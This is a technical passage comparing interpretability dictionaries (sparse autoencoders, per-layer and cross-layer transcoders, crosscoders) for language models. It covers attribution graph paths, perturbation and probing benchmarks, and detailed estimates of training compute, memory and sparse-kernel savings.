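On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made only of Copenhagen latents. The CLT graph replaces them all with latents at layer 1.

If later layers only amplify the feature, using one latent instead of seven is a real improvement. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the residual stream grows with depth, so a network has to keep strengthening a feature to stop newer information from drowning it out. Seven latents for this are redundant, and the chain they form breaks if any one is missing. If a dictionary had each latent with an independent probability of 90%, the chain would be complete only 48% of the time.

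But the PLT graph also shows some Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen each other at successive layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. If the language model does this too, the CLT graph gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism, like the CLT trained on the Boolean network. Path length and the replacement score would both improve whether or not the language model does this.

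A researcher could tell the two cases apart by suppressing the Denmark direction in the language model where it first appears and measuring the Copenhagen direction a few layers later. If the Copenhagen direction weakens, the two features reinforce each other, and the shorter path leaves out a real step.

### Predicting the effects of perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues ran more general tests of this kind. Over 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graph and recorded how much the latents after it changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Part of this agreement is automatic. With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another follows from the same linear weights that define the edge, so only effects through intermediate latents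 test the graph.

They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. The largest CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones, even though their reconstruction was better.

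PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs it grew somewhat faster over several layers. On this model, CLTs therefore have a clear advantage in the graph scores but not in predicting the effects of interventions. The intervention test matters more for a researcher who wants to know how the network computes something.

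### Probing and other benchmarks

Other tests measure whether the latents are useful for a task. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, applies eight metrics to more than 200 single-layer SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The metrics cover reconstruction, automated interpretability, how well a few latents can detect known concepts (sparse probing), and how well one concept can be separated from another. According to Shi and colleagues, the metrics rank SAE designs differently. One design led on five of the eight metrics, although its reconstruction was only middling.

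Some of the metrics are unreliable. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin, which rescored the same SAEs with new random seeds. The scores varied by 0.2% for some probing metrics and by 23% for one metric of concept separation. On artificial data, a dictionary with exactly correct directions and activations scored worse than 11 of 35 trained ones on another separation metric. Chanin advises against using either separation metric. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with largely random directions scored 0.69 on sparse probing, barely below the 0.72 of fully trained ones. Small differences between a crosscoder and an SAE on such tests are therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

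When dictionaries span many layers, a probing comparison also depends on how many latents each method offers. A probe that uses the best single latent from 18 SAEs with 16,384 latents each has 294,912 candidates, compared with 16,384 for a crosscoder of the same width. If none of the latents were informative and the best was chosen by accuracy on 200 examples, it would reach about 66% among the SAEs and 64% in the crosscoder by chance, although its true accuracy would be 50%. Scoring the chosen latent on new examples removes this bias. The larger pool may still contain a better latent, which is an advantage of the SAEs as a set but doesn't show that each SAE is better than the crosscoder.

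Researchers can handle this in two ways, depending on the use they have in mind:

- **One layer of interest:** fix the layer in advance and use the SAE for that layer alone. The crosscoder keeps its full dictionary, but for a strict comparison it should not read later layers.
- **The whole model:** let the probe search all layers, with the same total number of latents on both sides. Choose the latent and the layer on one set of examples and score them on another.

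For a fair comparison, a probe on a crosscoder should use the same total number of latents as a probe on a set of SAEs. If the SAE probe takes one latent from each of 18 SAEs, the crosscoder probe should use 18 latents.

Interventions need a further rule, because a crosscoder latent can act at many layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a latent's decoder vector at every layer can count its effect twice, since the addition at one layer already changes the next. They avoid this for CLTs by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer.

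Kaneko and colleagues instead adjust the strength of each intervention until it changes the output distribution by the same amount, 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token in their main test. At that level on GPT-2 Large, steering changed a classifier's probability of positive sentiment by 0.162 with TopK SAEs, 0.170 with CLTs and 0.178 with crosscoders. These differences are proportionally much smaller than those in KL divergence from reconstruction alone, which was 0.081, 0.067 and 0.060 respectively.

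## Comparing training compute

Training a CLT takes more computation than training PLTs with the same number of latents, because a CLT latent has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to and a PLT latent has only one. A researcher with a fixed budget could instead train larger PLTs or train them for longer. Whether the CLT is still the better choice can depend on how the researcher measures the budget.

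### Operations per token

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass computes gradients for the weights and for the matrix's inputs, each of which takes another two operations per weight. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token. *BARTER* (2026), a paper on training compact vision models, and *μpscaling small models* (2026), a paper on enlarging networks that are already trained, both use this approximation. A dictionary's encoder takes about four operations instead of six because the language model stays fixed and its activations need no gradient.

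Let $n$ be the width of the activations and $L$ the number of layers. Leaving out biases, the costs are:

| Dictionary | Total latents | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ SAEs or PLTs with $F$ latents each | $LF$ | $LnF$ | $LnF$ | $12LnF$ |
| Acausal crosscoder with $F$ latents | $F$ | $LnF$ | $LnF$ | $12LnF$ |
| CLT or weakly causal crosscoder, $F$ latents reading each layer | $LF$ | $LnF$ | $\tfrac{L(L+1)}{2}nF$ | $3L(L+3)nF$ |

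Training an acausal crosscoder with $F$ latents therefore takes as much compute as training $L$ SAEs with $F$ latents each. A CLT's encoders are the same size as those of PLTs with the same number of latents, but its decoders are $(L+1)/2$ times as large because each latent writes to $(L+1)/2$ layers on average. Training the CLT therefore takes $(L+3)/4$ times as much compute as training the PLTs.

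The rule assumes that training uses each stored weight once per token, which isn't true of every design. Demou and colleagues matched their factorized crosscoders to standard ones on parameters and training tokens. But if the software multiplies the small factors out into full encoder and decoder matrices, each token takes as many operations as in a standard crosscoder with the same number of latents, no matter how few parameters the factors have.

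### A CLT for Gemma 2 2B

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take $3.8\times10^{20}$ operations to train on 1 billion tokens. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so the formula gives:

- **Encoder weights:** $2\times10^6 \times 2{,}304 \approx 4.6$ billion.
- **Decoder weights:** each latent writes to 13.5 layers on average, so there are $13.5 \times 4.6 \approx 62.2$ billion.
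- **Operations:** $6 \times 66.8\times10^9 \times 10^9 \approx 4.0\times10^{20}$.

This is about 5% above the published estimate. The difference would disappear if we counted four operations per encoder weight and rounded 13.5 down to $L/2=13$. For the 9B model, with 42 layers, width 3,584, 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, the formula gives $7.3\times10^{21}$, again about 5% above Anthropic's $6.9\times10^{21}$.

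An H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50% efficiency, the 2B run would take about 210 H100 hours.

PLTs with the same 2 million latents have only 9.2 billion weights. Training them on the same tokens takes $5.5\times10^{19}$ operations, or about 31 H100 hours. Training the CLT takes 7.25 times as many operations, enough to train PLTs with 14.5 million latents or the original PLTs on 7.25 billion tokens.

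### Equal tokens, operations or time

The simplest comparison is to train both dictionaries on the same number of tokens. If they also have the same number of latents, this comparison shows which design makes better use of a given number of latents and tokens. However, in the Gemma example the CLT uses 7.25 times as much computation.

Matching operations removes that advantage, but the researcher must then decide how to divide each budget between latents and tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found that loss falls roughly as a power law in compute when this division is optimal. The optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster with the budget than the optimal number of training steps. The optimal division may differ between designs, and giving both the same number of tokens could leave one far from its best result. Each design should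 therefore get its own division, as in the 18-layer crosscoder experiment by Lindsey and colleagues.

Matching wall-clock time on the same hardware also accounts for the time spent moving data, but the result depends on software quality. Kaneko and colleagues timed training on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Their method, which links the latents of different layers, took about 1.5 times as long as SAEs.

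An invented example shows how the ranking can change. Suppose that at equal latents and tokens, the PLTs have an FVU of 0.200 and the CLT has 0.160. Suppose also that the PLTs' FVU falls as dictionary size to the power $-0.16$, the exponent that Zhuo and colleagues measured for their CLTs, and that L0 stays fixed. The researcher spends any extra budget on more PLT latents:

| Held equal | Relative size of the PLTs | FVU, PLTs | FVU, CLT | Lower error |
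|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents and tokens | 1 | 0.200 | 0.160 | CLT |
| Operations | 7.25 | 0.146 | 0.160 | PLTs |
| Time, with efficient sparse code for the CLT | 2 | 0.179 | 0.160 | CLT |
| Time, with a slow network | 15 | 0.130 | 0.160 | PLTs |

### From operations to hours

Open-source CLT training is still far from 50% efficiency. Draye and colleagues give the training times of two CLTs that they trained with CLT-Forge on eight H100s:

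| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 |
| Latents per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Weights, by the library's formula | 1.5 billion | 18.3 billion |
| Operations, at six per weight | $1.8\times10^{18}$ | $3.4\times10^{19}$ |
| H100 hours at 50% efficiency | 1 | 19 |
| Actual H100 hours | 41 | 141 |

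The last four rows are calculated from the published settings. The library's formula leaves out the decoders from each layer to its own MLP output. Including them would bring the Llama CLT to 20.4 billion weights. The paper gives 27.4 billion, but for a CLT with 48 latents per activation dimension instead of 32.

The Llama run took more than seven times as long as the estimate at 50% efficiency. It also needed 18 times as many operations as the GPT-2 run but only 3.5 times as many hours, partly because GPT-2 used slower 32-bit arithmetic. The number of operations therefore predicts training time poorly, even within one library.

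### Activations, network and memory

Collecting the activations used to train a dictionary also takes compute. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token. For Gemma 2 2B, with about 2.6 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens take about $5.2\times10^{18}$ operations. This is only 1% of the compute needed to train the CLT and 9% of that needed to train all 26 PLTs, but 2.4 times that needed to train one PLT. A single run of the model can supply activations for every layer. If a researcher instead reruns the whole model for each PLT, collecting activations takes more than twice as much compute as training the PLTs.

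Saving the activations avoids these reruns but takes a lot of storage. In their 2025 survey of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 1 billion tokens from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. Each token takes 131 kilobytes, because each of the 16 layers has one input and one output vector, with 2,048 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number. Draye and colleagues compressed the activations for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Their 8-bit format introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so a fair comparison should use the same format for both dictionaries.

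CLTs also require more data to be sent between GPUs. Each GPU usually holds some of the latents. A GPU with PLT latents from one layer contributes to one reconstructed vector per token, while a GPU with CLT latents can contribute to the vectors of all layers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder need the same number of operations per GPU, but the CLT needs $L$ times as much network bandwidth. In 16-bit numbers, one layer's reconstruction for Gemma 2 2B takes 4.6 kilobytes per token, and all 26 layers take 120 kilobytes. Ameisen and colleagues suggested reducing this traffic by exchanging only the active latents, and Zhuo and colleagues later did this in their 2.9-fold speed-up.

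Memory limits can rule out training a CLT altogether. The 2025 survey recommends 16-bit weights but found that Adam, the usual optimizer, generally needs its two running averages in 32-bit precision. Together these take 10 bytes per weight, not counting gradients. The Gemma CLT would need about 670 gigabytes, or at least nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The PLTs would need 92 gigabytes together, but a researcher can train them one at a time, using about 3.5 gigabytes for each.

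### Sparse kernels

Only a few latents are active on each token, so most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. Sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that skip these multiplications, help designs with large decoders the most. The table applies them to the Gemma example and ignores the small cost of the active latents:

| Operations for 1 billion tokens | CLT | PLTs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
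| Dense throughout | $4.0\times10^{20}$ | $5.5\times10^{19}$ | 7.25 |
| Sparse decoder | $2.8\times10^{19}$ | $2.8\times10^{19}$ | About 1 |
| Sparse decoder and sparse encoder gradients | $9\times10^{18}$ | $9\times10^{18}$ | About 1 |

A sparse decoder reduces the CLT's training compute by a factor of 14.5 and the PLTs' by only a factor of 2. Their encoders are the same size, so the difference comes from the CLT's larger decoder. The compute in the last row is harder to achieve with JumpReLU, because its straight-through estimator also sends gradients to some inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues think these gradients may be unimportant, but had not tested training without them.

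Sparse decoding reduces time much less than it reduces operations, because GPUs multiply dense matrices far more efficiently than they look up scattered rows. Draye and colleagues found that with 65,536 latents (32 per activation dimension), sparse decoding was faster only when fewer than about 100 latents were active, which means skipping more than 99.8% of the multiplications. This threshold rises with dictionary size, so wide dictionaries benefit more.

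McDougall and colleagues report that, with sparse kernels, the number of operations for their multi-layer dictionaries grew roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The number of parameters still grew quadratically, so they had to split the decoders over many devices. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest of their five Gemma 3 models.

### Tuning runs and warm starts

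Published compute figures usually cover the final run and leave out the tuning runs before it. In the Gemma example, ten full-size CLT runs use as much compute as about 70 PLT runs. Giving both designs the same number of trials therefore gives the CLT much more tuning compute, while matching their tuning compute lets the PLTs try many more settings.

Uneven tuning may also explain why studies disagree. Shi and colleagues contrast two comparisons of transcoders and SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, but the first Gemma Scope release found that transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues note that such comparisons are confounded when researchers tune the training recipe on their own method.

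Tuning can account for most of the compute a method uses. In one experiment in *μpscaling small models*, an enlarged network used 5.8 times fewer operations to reach the final loss of a network trained from scratch. Including all the compute used for tuning reduced this factor to about 1.4.

McDougall and colleagues started from trained single-layer dictionaries, which raises a similar problem in counting compute. The compute used to train those dictionaries is part of the total for anyone who has to train them first. A researcher who already has them can reasonably leave it out, provided that the single-layer side of the comparison can also start from existing dictionaries.

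### CLTs and PLTs at equal cost

Ameisen and colleagues report that with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some metrics and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer latents to reach a given performance, which makes up for the extra compute each latent takes. The 2025 survey describes the result as better replacement models for equal compute.

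The dictionary sizes that require equal training compute depend on the training schedule. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a CLT uses five times as much compute per token as PLTs with the same number of latents. If both train on the same tokens, PLTs with 10 million latents use as much compute as a CLT with 2 million. But Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps almost in proportion to the number of latents. If both designs follow that rule, total compute grows roughly with the square of dictionary size, and a CLT with about 4.5 million latents uses as much compute as the 10-million-latent PLTs.

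In the survey's independent test on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues trained PLTs with $2^{17}$ latents per layer and CLTs with $2^{15}$, all on 100 million tokens. By the formulas above, the CLTs had about 6% fewer weights, so both took nearly the same number of operations to train. CLTs generally gave higher replacement scores at the same L0, though not dramatically higher, with only a quarter as many latents. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

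This is the best evidence that the advantage of CLTs isn't just due to extra computation. But the main measure was the replacement score, which favors short paths whether or not the language model uses them. Testing how well the dictionaries predict the effects of interventions, at equal training compute, would be more informative.

The survey also reports results for the incremental CLT, which takes less compute to train than an ordinary CLT. It has one decoder per layer, shared by latents from all earlier layers, so it can train with as many operations as PLTs that have the same number of latents. At equal parameter counts, it performed about as well as PLTs, and with skip connections it was comparable to an ordinary CLT. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this result, which could mean that a CLT doesn't need a separate decoder for every pair of layers.

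### Weakly causal and windowed crosscoders

In the 18-layer experiment, weakly causal crosscoders fell between SAEs and acausal crosscoders in compute efficiency. To reach the same loss, they needed three to four times as many latents as acausal crosscoders, but roughly the same number of weights. An acausal latent has $36n$ weights and a weakly causal one has $10.5n$ on average, a ratio of 3.4.

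Those results come from dense decoders. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that sparse kernels might allow weakly causal crosscoders to beat SAEs, and a rough calculation supports this. It assumes equal training length and starts from the finding that acausal crosscoders need about twice as much compute as SAEs at large budgets:

| Operations for the same loss, relative to dense SAEs | Dense decoder | Sparse decoder |
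|---|---|---|
| 18 SAEs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Acausal crosscoder | 2 | 1 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 1.8–2.3 | 0.17–0.22 |

Sparse decoding helps SAEs and acausal crosscoders equally, because each has half of its weights in the encoder. It helps the weakly causal crosscoder more, because less than a tenth of that model's weights are in the encoder. In practice this advantage would be smaller, since sparse operations take longer than dense ones.

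Windowed crosscoders also reduce compute, by having each latent read from and write to only $K$ neighboring layers. With $F$ latents in total, they take $12KnF$ operations per token. For 18 layers and a window of six, this is a third of the compute of an acausal crosscoder with the same number of latents. But in experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, no intermediate window width stood out, because a smaller acausal crosscoder did about as well with the same compute. The match can only be approximate, since a window of one layer gives ordinary SAEs, which were more efficient at large compute budgets.

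These experiments don't show whether a window would work well for a CLT, whose latents read from only one layer however wide the window is. If each latent in the Gemma CLT could write to at most five layers, including its own, training would take about $1.6\times10^{20}$ operations instead of $4.0\times10^{20}$. That is still nearly three times the compute needed to train PLTs with the same number of latents.
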